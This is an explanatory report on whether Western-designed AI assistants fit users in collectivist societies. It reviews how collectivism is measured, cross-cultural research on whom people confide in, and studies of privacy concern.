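# Western-designed AI systems and users in collectivist societies: privacy, self-disclosure and how to judge the fit

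## What the claim says, and how a society's collectivism is measured

AI assistants are programs that answer questions and give advice in ordinary language. American companies make the best-known ones: OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. People all over the world bring personal matters to them, including people in societies where parents, relatives and close colleagues have a large say in what someone decides. Critics argue that these products carry Western assumptions about what a person reveals, to whom, and who may see it, and that they therefore serve such users worse. Judging that argument for a real product requires knowing exactly what the critics claim and how researchers establish that a society, or a single user, is collectivist.

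In *AI fluency hides a persistent Western bias*, Gareth Barkin (2026), an anthropologist who has studied Indonesia for more than 30 years, gives an example of what the critics have in mind. He reports that a friend in Indonesia asked ChatGPT, in Indonesian, how to handle a difficult family dispute. The reply was fluent and had the right tone, but the advice was to put his own preferences first, speak directly, and consider cutting off relatives who did not respect his boundaries. According to Barkin, consensus and social harmony tend to count for more in Indonesian life. The friend noticed the mismatch and distrusted the advice.

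Barkin then put questions in English and Indonesian to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The most revealing questions used the word *malu*. Translators often render it as "shame", but anthropologists describe something closer to an awareness of one's place among other people. Someone may feel malu after speaking out of turn in front of elders, or when a relative's conduct reflects badly on the household. The models mentioned this social side when Barkin asked for a definition, but all three treated malu as a private emotion when he used the word in a scenario. One representative answer recommended self-reflection and confidence-building.

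This evidence is suggestive but thin. The family dispute is a single reply, retold by someone with a thesis to defend. Barkin's newspaper account of the later tests doesn't give the number of questions or a rule for scoring the answers. Barkin judges all the answers from personal knowledge of Indonesia, which is considerable but is not a survey of the people who use these products.

### The claim in four parts

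The Indonesian case also runs together several claims that could be true or false separately. Pulled apart, the critics' argument goes like this:

1. The product has Western norms built into it. Its defaults, its questions or its advice presuppose a person who decides alone, speaks openly and owns the information he or she shares.
2. Users in collectivist societies hold different norms.
3. The mismatch hinders use. Users hold back what the assistant would need to know, misread its answers, follow advice that damages them, or give up on it.
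4. The burden falls on these users unfairly.

Each part of the claim can be false while the others are true. A product may be designed around Western norms, but its users in Jakarta may share them. Users may hold different norms and be no worse off, because they discount the advice as Barkin's friend did. A mismatch may also burden users without being unfair, if users elsewhere bear a similar burden or nobody could reasonably remove it.

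Keeping the parts of the claim separate also shows that much of the literature addresses only one of them. Many studies put survey questions to a model and compare its answers with national results. *Calibrated to Whom?* (Asseri and Asseri, 2026) summarises the recurring finding that the answers resemble those of the United States or other Western countries. This finding supports the claim about built-in norms, but it does not show what users want, what they disclose or whether they are harmed.

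### The words the claim depends on

Self-disclosure means telling another party personal information about oneself. *An Open Model for Researching the Role of Culture in Online Self-Disclosure* (Bauer, Schmid and Strauss, 2018) includes facts, experiences, thoughts and feelings, as long as the other party did not already know them. Researchers measure self-disclosure by breadth (how many topics), depth (how intimate), honesty and valence (how positive or negative the content is). A user who tells a chatbot about twenty trivial topics discloses with more breadth but less depth than a user who tells it only one thing, which they have told nobody else.

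A person's in-group is the people they owe loyalty to and whose opinions count, such as family or close colleagues. Face is a person's or family's standing in the eyes of others, and open disagreement or revealed trouble can damage it. In the case of Barkin's friend, the dispute was within his in-group, and asking an outsider about it could make the family lose face if word got out.

Individualism and collectivism describe how far people in a society prioritize personal goals and choice, or the goals and expectations of their group. Self-construal describes how far one person sees the self as independent of others or connected to them. The two are easy to confuse, and many of the problems described later in this section arose because researchers confused them.

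Privacy has at least three meanings in this literature. The oldest and most familiar is control over information about oneself. In this sense, the friend has privacy if he decides what to type and can limit what the company does with it. A second is regulating boundaries, which means continually opening and closing oneself or one's household to others. People do this with walls and locks, but also with manners and silence. Javanese families, for example, lived in unfenced houses and kept visitors at a distance with etiquette and by hiding their feelings, so the lack of a fence (or, today, of a passcode) is poor evidence that people do not care about privacy.

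The third view is called contextual integrity. It holds that a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of the setting it came from. Those norms cover who sends what, about whom, to whom and on what terms. As Bauer and colleagues point out, these norms vary across groups, so the same disclosure may be proper in one group and improper in another.

How we judge a product depends on which of these views we take. Suppose the Indonesian dispute concerned a sister's debts. If privacy is control, the friend has little cause for complaint as long as the company keeps to its terms, because he typed the details freely. If privacy is boundary regulation, it matters whether the household as a whole meant to share the matter with an outsider. If privacy is contextual integrity, we must ask whether something said in a family kitchen may be sent to a company's servers at all. The friend's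 consent does not settle that question, because the information is also the sister's.

### Hofstede's national index

To test whether users in collectivist societies hold different norms, researchers must first identify which societies are collectivist. The measure they use most often comes from the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, who surveyed IBM employees in many countries between 1967 and 1973 and published national scores in 1980. *New developments in Hofstede's Individualism-Collectivism* (Komisarof and Akaliyski, 2025) quotes his definition of the individualism-collectivism dimension as "the degree to which people in a society are integrated into groups". Hofstede scored every country on a single scale, so low individualism means high collectivism.

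The current version of his questionnaire is Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013). Respondents imagine an ideal job and rate how important its various features would be, from 1 ("of utmost importance") to 5 ("of very little or no importance"). Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, list the four features that make up the individualism score: time for personal or home life (question 1), security of employment (question 4), interesting work (question 6) and a job that family and friends respect (question 9). *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (2024) reproduces the formula:

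IDV = 35 × (m04 − m01) + 35 × (m09 − m06) + C

Here m04 is the sample's mean answer to question 4, and so on. An answer of 1 stands for the greatest importance, so the higher the mean, the less people care. The score rises when people care more about free time than about job security, and more about interesting work than about a job their family respects. *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning* (2025) explains that the factor 35 stretches the answers towards a scale of 0 to 100. The constant C moves a whole sample's score up or down.

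Suppose an invented sample has means of 1.8 for free time, 2.0 for security, 1.7 for interesting work and 2.6 for a respected job. Its score is 35 × (2.0 − 1.8) + 35 × (2.6 − 1.7) + C, or 38.5 + C. Changing one mean by 0.1 changes the score by 3.5 points, so differences of a few points between countries deserve no weight.

Each researcher chooses the constant C, and nobody has published the constants behind the official country scores. Asseri and Asseri conclude that the distance between a new score and a published one has no definite meaning. They also report the manual's warning that scores are comparable only between samples that match in everything except nationality, and that new scores are not comparable with the published ones. So a company that surveys its Indonesian users, gets 45 and looks up the American figure learns nothing from the comparison. It would have to survey matched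 American users in the same study, so that C cancels out.

Even then, the four questions may not measure one thing. Gerlach and Eriksson included them in a survey of 22,863 people in 57 countries and calculated Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 when answers to a scale's questions rise and fall together from country to country. Researchers usually want at least 0.70, but the individualism scale scored 0.04. Hofstede had answered an earlier critique of this sort by suggesting that the samples were badly matched, so Gerlach and Eriksson repeated the calculation with only female students aged 18 to 28 and got 0.13. The new country scores also correlated at only 0.23 with the official ones. Most respondents were students, which is a limitation, but that alone seems unlikely to explain figures this low.

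The older national scores are better supported than the current questionnaire, but by less than their popularity suggests. Gerlach and Eriksson cite a meta-analysis in which later studies reproduced Hofstede's country differences fairly closely, though the match has weakened over time. Komisarof and Akaliyski list the objections on which scholars now largely agree. The data are more than 50 years old. IBM's staff were educated and middle class, which made them roughly average citizens in France but roughly the top 5 per cent in India. Some countries' scores are experts' estimates rather than survey results. The original questions concerned personal time, freedom and challenge at work on the individualist side, and training, physical conditions and use of skills on the collectivist side. Physical conditions such as good ventilation have little obvious connection to family loyalty.

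What the index can do is rank countries roughly, for research about countries. It contains nothing about secrets, confidants or phones.

### Indexes from the World Values Survey

The World Values Survey has better samples. Since 1981, its researchers have surveyed nationally representative samples in over 100 countries about values, in waves roughly five years apart. Many scholars treat the results as the standard record of what people in a country believe. The survey has no single official measure of collectivism, so researchers build their own from questions they select.

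Researchers use quite different survey questions to measure collectivism. Michael Minkov, a former collaborator of Hofstede's, and Anneli Kaasa scored 47 countries using only three questions, on which respondents rated how justifiable they find homosexuality, abortion and divorce on a ten-point scale. In *Individualism–Collectivism*, Akaliyski, Vignoles and colleagues (2025) built a broader index for 102 countries and territories, with three facets: freedom versus conformity, tolerance of differences versus exclusion, and equality versus discrimination. Its questions include which qualities parents should encourage in children and whether respondents would mind having homosexual neighbours.

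Akaliyski and colleagues conclude that Hofstede's scores substantially overstate individualism in English-speaking countries and collectivism in East Asia. The paper's *Online Supplementary Materials* give the correlations among five national measures across 37 countries. Hofstede's index correlates less strongly with the other four (0.70 to 0.79) than they do with one another (0.81 to 0.92). Still, 0.70 is a high correlation, and the choice of measure doesn't affect a comparison as broad as whether Sweden is more individualist than Pakistan. The measures differ on particular countries, some of which are large markets.

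The newer indexes also have a weakness, because in several countries interviewers did not ask the most sensitive questions or the data lack the answers. For the seventh wave, answers on whether homosexual couples make equally good parents were missing for nine countries, including Egypt, Iran, Iraq and Morocco, so the researchers estimated them from answers to related questions. The estimates look reasonable, and the overall scale barely changes without them. But the missing answers are mostly from the Middle East, North Africa and Central Asia, so data are scarcest in some of the places where critics of Western-designed AI would most want them.

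Acceptance of divorce may also tell us little about self-disclosure, because it is an attitude to other people's conduct. Someone may find divorce entirely justifiable and still never mention her own to anyone outside the family.

### Scales for individual people

Neither kind of national index can score a person. Hofstede validated his instrument only for groups, so *Investigating the Role of Cultural Values in Adopting Large Language Models* (2024), a survey study of AI use in software engineering, used scales that others had built for individuals. Respondents mark how much they agree with statements like "I tend to do my own thing" or "Before making a decision, I always consult with others".

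*Rethinking Individualism and Collectivism* (Oyserman, Coon and Kemmelmeier, 2002) reviewed the scales then in use and pooled the results of 83 studies that compared Americans with people in other countries, or European Americans with other groups in the United States. It found 27 distinct scales. Most of the individualism scales (83 per cent) covered personal independence and most of the collectivism scales (85 per cent) covered duty to the group, but their content otherwise varied widely. About a fifth of the individualism scales included an item on privacy, such as "I like my privacy".

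If the individualism scale already contains a privacy item, a correlation between individualism and concern for privacy is partly built into the measure. Researchers studying disclosure can fix this by dropping the item and recalculating, but they have to read the scale to know that they need to.

The pooled results support the common picture overall but contradict some of its details. European Americans were on average more individualist and less collectivist than others. However, they were no more individualist than African Americans or Latinos, and no less collectivist than Japanese or Koreans. Among Asian groups, only the Chinese differed strongly from European Americans on both measures. Oyserman and colleagues also considered the evidence sufficient to conclude that Americans did not differ in individualism from people in Indonesia, the country in Barkin's story.

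This may look more damaging to the critics than it is. The studies date from 1980 to 1999, and over 80 per cent of them used undergraduates, who tend to come from better-off families and to be more individualist than their compatriots, so the pooled figures may understate the gap between whole populations. More importantly, Oyserman and colleagues treat individualism and collectivism as separate dimensions rather than opposite ends of one scale. A person can prize independence and also feel bound to support a cousin. Indonesians could match Americans in individualism and still feel stronger duties to the family, which the chatbot's advice ignored. A study that measures only individualism, as Hofstede's index does, cannot detect this difference.

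Rating scales pose a further difficulty because people judge themselves against those around them. A woman in a town where everybody asks their parents before taking a job may rate herself as average on "I always consult with others", while a woman in Seattle who asks her mother for advice twice a year may rate herself high. Heine, Lehman and colleagues named this the reference-group effect in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* (2002). Experts on the cultures agreed that East Asians are more collectivist than North Americans, but comparisons of average ratings failed to show it. When Heine and colleagues changed the group with which respondents compared themselves, the expected difference grew. They also found larger differences between people of different cultural backgrounds living in one country than between people living in different countries,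 as one would expect if neighbours share a standard of comparison.

Defenders of the usual East–West contrast can use the reference group effect to explain awkward results, but they could also abuse it, since any missing difference can be attributed to it. The preprint *What’s wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?* calls the effect widely discussed but under-examined. Two sensible precautions are to ask about conduct ("Whom did you consult before your last change of job?") as well as agreement with general statements, and to separate what people want from what they think is normal. In the dataset behind *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), for example, participants answer 21 items from a survey by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and 24 from Hofstede's questionnaire twice, once for themselves and once for most people in their culture. The second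 answer may matter as much as the first for disclosure, because a user who personally sees no harm in discussing a family quarrel may still expect others to disapprove.

### Why Japan keeps changing places

How Japan compares with the United States depends on which instrument is used. Textbooks often present Japan as the collectivist opposite of the United States, and Hofstede's original individualism scores put the two far apart, at 46 and 91. In October 2023 The Culture Factor, a consultancy that sells training based on Hofstede's work, replaced its individualism scores with newer ones by Minkov and colleagues, which put Japan at 62 and the United States at 60. An entry in The Culture Factor's *Frequently asked questions* addresses the fall in the American score and refers readers to *A revision of Hofstede's individualism-collectivism dimension* (2017), a study of 52,974 people in 56 countries.

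| Measure | What respondents answer | Japan compared with the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Hofstede's original index | Questions about work goals, put to IBM employees | Much less individualist (46 against 91) |
| The Culture Factor's score since 2023 | Statements on rules, conflict, religion, status, favours and punctuality, or questions on homosexuality, abortion and divorce, depending on the country | About equal (62 against 60) |
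| Schwartz's index of autonomy against embeddedness | Questions about values | Slightly more autonomous |
| Individual rating scales, pooled by Oyserman and colleagues | Agreement with statements about oneself | Slightly less individualist, but no more collectivist |

The choice of questions explains part of the difference. Americans are religious for people in such a rich country, and they remain divided over abortion and gay rights. An index that counts religious observance or sexual morality as conformity will therefore lower the individualism score of the United States but not that of secular Japan. An index based on what people want from a job doesn't measure religion or sexual morality.

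The rest depends on which group is meant. Komisarof and Akaliyski report the argument that extended families matter less in Japan than they used to, which makes the country look individualist if "the group" means kin, clan or religion. But Japanese companies and even university clubs can demand loyalty and conformity much as families do elsewhere, and if those count, Japan looks collectivist. The two scholars reached different conclusions and agreed to leave the matter open. Komisarof, an American with 27 years in Japan, finds it plainly the more collectivist country, while Akaliyski, an Eastern European who lived there for two years, finds it far more individualist than its reputation suggests.

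Someone judging a product doesn't need to settle this argument, but should consider which in-group the product involves. An assistant for household budgets and an assistant for office work involve different in-groups, even in the same city, so no single collectivism score for Japan covers both.

### When countries and people point in opposite directions

Even if the national scores were perfect, we could not infer from them how a given user behaves. Inferring how individuals behave from a relation found between countries is an error called the ecological fallacy, and a small invented example shows how badly it can mislead.

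Two people live in society L, where average individualism is low, and two in society H, where it is high. Each person has a score for individualism and a score for how much they disclose to a chatbot.

| Person | Society | Individualism | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | L | 2 | 6 |
| B | L | 4 | 7 |
| C | H | 4 | 3 |
| D | H | 6 | 4 |

Within both society L and society H, the more individualist person discloses more, with two extra points of individualism going with one extra point of disclosure. The relationship reverses when we compare the societies' averages. Society L has a mean individualism of 3 and a mean disclosure of 6.5, while society H has means of 5 and 3.5, respectively. Society H is therefore two points higher on individualism but three points lower on disclosure.

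Both relations are real and run in opposite directions. A product team that saw only the national averages would conclude that individualists disclose less and expect B to tell the assistant less than A, but B tells it more. Pooling all four people without regard to country leads to the same mistake, because a line fitted through the four points also slopes downwards.

The mistake can also be made in the other direction. A researcher who studied only society L would find that disclosure rises by half a point for each point of individualism. If they extended that line to society H, where mean individualism is 5, they would predict a disclosure of 7.5, but the true figure is 3.5.

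Persons B and C show why. Both score 4 on individualism, but B discloses 7 and C discloses 3. Since they are equally individualist, the difference comes from something about where they live. It might be the law, the price of the service, or relational mobility, which is how easily people can form new relationships and leave old ones.

Real data show that the two levels can differ in this way, at least in structure. Komisarof and Akaliyski describe a set of 14 questions that formed two dimensions, one of them individualism–collectivism, when Minkov compared countries. When Minkov and colleagues analysed individual Americans' answers to the same questions, they found four dimensions, none of which matched either national one. Another study that Komisarof and Akaliyski cite found seven separate dimensions of self-construal, with both Japan and the United States above average on some and below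 it on others. Hofstede himself warned that cultures "are not king-size individuals", but according to Oyserman and colleagues, a large proportion of researchers went on using his country scores as stand-ins for personal ones.

Testing a claim about users requires scores from individual users. If critics say that collectivist users tell an assistant less, or find its advice less fitting, researchers have to measure each person's collectivism along with their disclosure or their rating of the advice, and compare people within each country before comparing countries. National scores are suitable only for claims about countries, for example that more collectivist countries pass weaker privacy laws. For those claims each country counts as one observation, so a study of two countries with a thousand respondents in each has a sample size of two.

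In *Comparative privacy research*, Masur, Epstein and colleagues (2025) similarly require researchers to justify their unit of comparison and to check that what they compare is comparable across settings. A company also has a practical reason to choose its unit carefully. Younger and better-educated people in large cities tend to hold more individualist values than other people in their country. If they make up most of an assistant's users in Indonesia, even a perfectly accurate score for Indonesia would describe the wrong population.

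## Establish whom people confide in, and why it differs between societies

Even a sound collectivism score from the right users doesn't show whom they talk to when something goes wrong. Researchers have studied that directly since at least the 1970s, mostly by giving questionnaires to students in the United States and East Asia. They have broadly found that Americans disclose more about themselves than Japanese or Chinese people do, but the size of the difference and the reason for it depend on who is listening.

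### The older finding

Dean Barnlund, an American communication researcher, taught in Tokyo in 1968 and 1972. As Long explains in *Intercultural Communication and Stereotypes*, Barnlund divided the self into a public part that people are comfortable sharing, a private part that they are not, and a part unknown even to themselves. He proposed that the public part is smaller for Japanese people than for Americans, so a Japanese speaker who has been as open as good manners allow seems standoffish to an American, and the American seems pushy to the Japanese speaker.

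Long describes a test, published in 1975, in which Barnlund gave 122 Japanese and 42 American students a list of 34 adjectives and asked them to pick the five that best described how each nation's people communicate among themselves. Both groups tended to call the Japanese reserved, formal and cautious, and the Americans frank, informal and spontaneous. Long rightly calls this evidence indirect, since two groups can share a stereotype that is wrong. According to *Reaction Profiles by Americans, Chinese, Japanese, Thai, and Vietnamese*, Barnlund also gave students questionnaires about self-disclosure itself.

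The standard reference on self-disclosure among Chinese people is G. Chen's 1995 comparison with Americans. *A Tale of Two Cultures* (Mondal, Punuru and colleagues, 2023) reports that Chen found Americans disclosed more about opinions, interests, work, finances, personality and the body. It also cites Gudykunst and Nishida, who found that people in collectivist countries talk more about school or work, money and physical condition. The two results are hard to reconcile on work, money and the body, so it is not safe to assume that Americans disclose more on every subject.

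According to Yea Wen Chen's *The Twain Have Met* (2006), Barnlund himself objected in 1989 that self-disclosure is a Western concept and that traditional Japanese friendships seldom involve intimate disclosure. If he is right, a low score on a disclosure scale is not evidence of a weak friendship.

### Friends, relatives and relational mobility

The best-known attempt to explain the gap comes from Schug, Yuki and Maddux (2010), in *Relational Mobility Explains Between- and Within-Culture Differences in Self-Disclosure to Close Friends*. They asked 74 students in northern Japan and 93 in the American Midwest to rate, from 1 (not at all likely) to 5 (extremely likely), how likely they would be to tell their closest friend and their closest family member about their biggest secret, most embarrassing experience, greatest failure, greatest worry and the worst thing that had ever happened to them.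 The questions therefore measure only how deeply people disclose unpleasant matters.

The students also completed a 12-item questionnaire on relational mobility, with statements about the people around them such as "They can choose who they interact with". On a scale from 1 to 6, the Americans averaged 4.41 and the Japanese 3.79.

| Listener | Japanese students | American students | Correlation with relational mobility (Japan, US) |
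|---|---|---|---|
| Closest friend | 3.46 | 4.15 | 0.29, 0.27 |
| Closest family member | 2.80 | 3.61 | 0.13, 0.12 (neither statistically significant) |

These figures show that students in both countries would tell a friend more than a relative, which will seem odd to anyone who expects collectivists to keep their troubles within the family. The Americans would tell a relative more than the Japanese would tell their closest friend.

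Schug and colleagues then tested whether relational mobility accounts for the difference between countries in what students tell friends. When they predicted disclosure from country, controlling for gender, the standardised coefficient for country was 0.28 (zero would mean no relation). If country matters because of mobility, that coefficient should shrink when each student's mobility score is added. It fell to 0.13, which is not statistically significant.

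The link from country to mobility was 0.49 and the link from mobility to disclosure was 0.29. Multiplying the two gives 0.14, half of the original 0.28 link from country to disclosure, so mobility accounts for about half of the gap in this sample. A sample of 167 students is too small to show whether the other half is real. Closeness did not explain the country difference, even though the Americans felt closer to their friends.

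Japan and the United States differ in much besides mobility, so Schug and colleagues ran their second study only in Japan. They asked 94 students the same questions, and also how many new friends and acquaintances they had made recently (an average of 4.8 a month). Disclosure to a friend correlated at 0.23 with the mobility scale and 0.22 with the number of new acquaintances. Disclosure to a family member correlated with neither (0.00 and −0.04).

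The result for friends therefore holds between people as well as between countries, so it is not an example of the ecological fallacy. But the correlation among students is weak, at 0.23. Mobility accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation among them, so it would be a poor guide to what any one user will reveal.

### Why fixed ties make people careful

If a student has failed an exam and hidden it, she may have good reason to tell her best friend. Where people change friends easily, either of them might drift away, so each has reason to show that she is committed. Telling the secret shows commitment because the student would be unlikely to share something that could hurt her with a person she didn't trust. If the friend repeats the story, the student loses a friend but can find others.

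In a town where a person's friends are the people she grew up with and will work beside, she gains little by confiding in them, because they will still be there next year either way. If her secret gets out, the people who hear it are the ones she has to live with, and she has no other circle to join. Keeping quiet is then sensible, even if she values friendship as much as anyone. Schug makes the same point in the Association for Psychological Science's *Friends Share Personal Details to Strengthen Relationships in United States*, saying that putting effort into relationships may bring more benefit in the individualist country because relationships there are easier to lose.

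The evidence covers only part of this argument. In the second study, students who agreed with statements such as "Telling others about my problems is a good way to strengthen relationships with others" disclosed more to friends. This motive statistically explained the effect of mobility, but the result was borderline (p = 0.054 on one measure of mobility and slightly below 0.05 on the other). Some of the link between motive and disclosure is to be expected, since the statements are themselves about telling people one's problems. Schug and colleagues did not measure fear of a damaged reputation, which is the other half of the mechanism. The argument also has a logical gap. If friends are easy to replace, losing one through neglect should matter less too, so the theory holds only if the greater risk of drifting apart outweighs the smaller harm from losing a friend.

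The evidence is also limited because the students reported what they would do rather than what they had done, and because all the data are correlational. The Japanese sample came from Hokkaido, which some researchers consider unusually individualist. In the first study, men made up 57 per cent of the Japanese sample but 23 per cent of the American one. Women disclosed more than men, although the analysis controlled for gender.

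For a product that gives family advice, the lower row of the table matters most. The country gap for relatives (0.81) was at least as large as the gap for friends (0.69), and mobility does not explain it. Schug and colleagues had expected mobility not to matter for relatives, because people cannot easily swap one family for another. Something else must therefore make Japanese students confide less in their relatives.

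### Getting support without stating the problem

Research on how people cope with stress suggests one possible reason for the difference. *Culture and Social Support* (Kim, Sherman and Taylor, 2008) reviews studies in which Asians and Asian Americans reported asking for help less than European Americans did. The researchers considered three explanations: people get help without having to ask, they believe they should solve their own problems, or they worry about how asking will affect the relationship. Asian Americans agreed more with all three, but only the third accounted for the difference. They feared losing face, disturbing the group's harmony and being criticised.

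Experiments support this explanation. In *Pursuit of Comfort and Pursuit of Harmony* (Kim, Sherman and colleagues, 2006), students wrote about their own goals, those of a group close to them, or those of a group that meant little to them, then said how they would cope with their most pressing social problem. Asian Americans were less willing to seek support after writing about the group close to them, while the topic made no difference to European Americans. In another study, a hidden camera recorded couples as one partner prepared a stressful speech and the other worked on a puzzle. Asian Americans asked for more help when their partner's puzzle was easy, while the puzzle's difficulty did not affect how often European Americans asked.

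Asian Americans can still get support without discussing their problems. Kim and colleagues distinguish explicit support, which a person gets by raising a problem, from implicit support, which comes from being with close people, or just thinking of them, without mentioning the problem. In a week-long diary study, Korean students used more implicit support than European Americans did. On days when the Koreans discussed a problem, they were more satisfied with life but also felt more regret and shame.

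*Cultural Differences in the Impact of Social Support* (Taylor, Welch and colleagues, 2007) compared the two kinds of support in the laboratory. Before giving a speech and taking a mental arithmetic test, 81 students each did one of three tasks. They wrote about a group they were close to, wrote a letter asking someone close for advice and support, or described campus landmarks. Among Asians and Asian Americans, stress and the stress hormone cortisol rose more after the letter than after the other two tasks. European Americans tended to show more stress after writing about their group than after the letter. There were only about 13 students from each cultural group in each task, several of the differences were statistically borderline, and the study found no effect on heart rate or blood pressure.

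The distinction is awkward for an AI assistant because a user can hardly get advice from it without typing out the problem, which makes its support explicit. Kim and colleagues also warn that an American teacher or manager can wrongly assume that people who don't ask for help are content. A product team could make the same mistake about users who never raise anything personal.

### When the listener is the public

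Mondal and colleagues looked at public conversations, whereas the studies so far concern private ones, mostly among students. They collected 2,368,547 English-language tweets from the United States and India, dated August 2019, December 2019 or January 2020, that contained words for relationships, such as "mom" or "boss". A program kept only the tweets in which the word referred to someone in the writer's own life, which left 417,953 American and 33,591 Indian tweets.

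Simple counts of these tweets can mislead. Americans were 7.3 times as likely as Indians to mention extended family, relative to other relationships, which is the reverse of what one would expect. But Mondal and colleagues had asked 63 Americans and 58 Indians to sort the words into categories, and the Indians put aunts, uncles and cousins under "family" rather than "extended family". Much of the difference may therefore come from the sorting. The word "bro" counted as family in the American list and as a friend in the Indian one, which makes the counts even harder to compare.

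Complaints made up 10.6 per cent of the American tweets and 2.9 per cent of the Indian ones. Americans tended to complain about their relatives, while Indians tended to complain about companies and other organisations. The Indian tweets also expressed joy more often (42 per cent, against 36 per cent of the American ones), which fits the idea that people protect harmony within their in-group in public.

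A slightly larger share of American tweets than Indian ones contained financial information (4.7 per cent against 3.7), but this difference alone doesn't show that Indians are more guarded. Among tweets that mentioned money close to a word for a relationship, "help" appeared about four times as often in the Indian ones. "Salary" appeared in 8 per cent of the Indian tweets in this group and 0.2 per cent of the American ones, often because the writer gave a salary to parents. The group included only about 125 Indian tweets, so the 8 per cent amounts to ten tweets, which is too few to establish a national norm.

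The sample also excludes everything Indians wrote in Hindi, Tamil or other languages. Because Mondal and colleagues collected only tweets with relationship words, they could not tell in which country people disclose more about relationships overall.

### Naming the listener

An assessor therefore cannot usefully say whether these users disclose without specifying to whom. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Disclosing Your Self To Others* states that people of Asian descent tend to disclose less than people of European ancestry. A designer who took that as a rule might remove personal questions from an assistant for all of Asia, even though some Indians ask the public for help with a bank loan and a Japanese student may tell a friend something they would not tell any relative. Mondal and colleagues also cite research in which people in collectivist countries reveal more sensitive information on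 social media than people in individualist ones, apparently because they use it mainly with people they already know.

An average over listeners is no better. The Japanese students' scores for friends and relatives average 3.13, which matches neither score. An assessor should ask about each listener separately and include the chatbot as one of them.

### Two predictions for a chatbot

The research supports two opposite predictions about that last listener.

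One possibility is that people who have learned not to bring their troubles to others keep the habit whoever is listening. Kim and colleagues cite a study of Japanese and American participants in which those who seldom sought support from people they knew were also less willing to see a professional about psychological problems, even though a therapist is normally not a relative or friend. The letter experiment is consistent with this, because writing the request was stressful before any friend had answered. But the letter was addressed to someone close, and a therapist is still a person who can form an opinion of the client.

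The rival prediction is that if fixed social ties make people reticent, they will open up to a machine, which stands outside their social network. It can't drop the user or be too busy to help, and it isn't part of the family whose harmony the user wants to protect. Barkin's Indonesian friend, who took a family dispute to ChatGPT, fits this prediction, though he is only one case. The prediction also depends on relatives being unable to read the conversation.

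The mechanism described by Schug and colleagues also implies that the gap between the countries should close when people confide in a machine. Doing so doesn't strengthen a friendship, so Americans lose one of their reasons to confide and should disclose less, while Japanese users lose one of their reasons not to and should disclose more. Finding that Japanese users tell a chatbot little would not settle whether the gap closes, because Americans might tell it equally little.

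A fair test would ask each participant in both countries the five questions about a friend, a relative and a chatbot. If reticence carries over to chatbots, the gap between the countries should be close to the 0.69 points found for friends, and people who see little relational mobility around them should tell the chatbot less. If it doesn't, the gap should be near zero and relational mobility should make no difference.

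The test also needs a sixth question, about a relative's secret, because all five original items concern the respondent's own life. Someone may happily tell a machine about a failed exam but refuse to mention a sister's debts, out of loyalty to her, not fear of gossip.

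## Measure what people count as a breach of privacy

Whether a user tells a chatbot about a sister's debts depends partly on who might see the conversation. The evidence is mixed on whether members of collectivist societies worry less about this, partly because studies asked about different things: what a company might do with someone's data, what the government might do, or what a neighbour might find out. Many people believe that members of these societies do worry less, because they live closely with others and are used to sharing. If that is right, a company can assume that privacy settings strict enough for Americans will more than satisfy Indonesians.

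### Concern scales and vignettes

Most of the research uses scales of privacy concern, which measure how worried people are about what others may do with their information. *Regional Differences in Information Privacy Concerns After the Facebook-Cambridge Analytica Data Scandal* (González-Pizarro, Figueroa and colleagues, 2022) describes the two most common scales. The older one has 15 items about whether organisations collect too much data, use it for new purposes without permission, let the wrong people see it, or fail to prevent errors. The later one, for internet users, has ten items about data collection, users' control over it, and their awareness of what organisations do.

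A scale is quick, and it gives each person a score that researchers can compare with that person's collectivism. But its questions are about worry in general, so researchers don't know what situation the respondent had in mind. People also decide whether they are "very concerned" by comparing themselves with those around them, which is known as the reference-group effect. Translation is difficult too. González-Pizarro and colleagues cite research that found no equivalent of the English word "privacy" in Arabic, Dutch, Japanese or Russian, although speakers of these languages do value privacy.

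The main alternative is the vignette, a short description of an invented situation. In studies based on contextual integrity, each vignette states what information goes to whom and on what terms, and respondents rate how appropriate that is. The researcher varies these details at random, so if the average rating changes with a detail, that detail is the likely reason. Gerdon (2024), in *Attitudes on Data Use for Public Benefit*, gives the example of people who willingly tell a doctor about their health but would be outraged if their employer asked. Unlike a general scale, two vignettes can show that difference.

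Vignettes take longer to answer, and they can't show the effect of details the researcher didn't think to vary. What people say about an invented case may also differ from what they would tolerate in real life.

### Evidence that collectivists worry less

González-Pizarro and colleagues summarise a survey by Cho and colleagues (2009) of 1,261 people in Seoul, Singapore, Bangalore, Sydney and New York. Participants in Australia and the United States, the two individualist countries, were more concerned about online privacy on a five-question scale. Cho and colleagues reasoned that individualists object more to intrusions because they place more value on private life and independence from the group.

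The survey covered many people but only five cities, which also differ in their laws and in how long their residents have been online. Bellman, Johnson and colleagues (2004), in *International Differences in Information Privacy Concerns*, accounted for internet experience and privacy law in a survey of 38 countries. People in more individualist countries worried more about improper access to their data and about its reuse without permission. However, this second survey had only 534 participants, about 14 per country, and Bellman and colleagues concluded that cultural differences affected these concerns at least partly through privacy law.

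Krasnova and colleagues (2012) compared social network users in the United States and Germany. *Perceived Risks and Benefits of Online Self-Disclosure* (Bauer and Schiffinger, 2016) reports their finding that two of Hofstede's dimensions, individualism and uncertainty avoidance (discomfort with ambiguity), changed how strongly people's beliefs about risks and benefits affected what they disclosed. This is weak support for the common belief, because neither country is a typical collectivist society and the study concerns how people act on their worries rather than how much they worry.

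### Evidence that they worry as much or more

In *The cross-cultural psychology of Internet privacy concern*, Thomson describes a 2015 study with Masaki Yuki and Naoya Ito that surveyed hundreds of social network users in Japan and the United States. The Japanese users were more concerned about privacy. Their lower general trust, meaning belief in the goodwill of strangers, partly explained why they worried more about what a stranger might do with leaked information.

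Thomson and his co-authors trace the difference in trust to relational mobility. People who often meet newcomers miss out on useful relationships if they can't trust strangers. People who mostly deal with those they already know have less need to learn to trust strangers. The data fitted this account. Users who saw more relational mobility around them trusted strangers more, and those who trusted strangers more worried less. A survey at one point in time can't show which of these came first.

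The study also complicates the idea that people with fixed social ties will open up to a machine because it is outside their social circle, since the company that runs it is outside that circle too. A Japanese user might confide in a chatbot because it won't gossip with her friends, or hold back because she doesn't trust the company.

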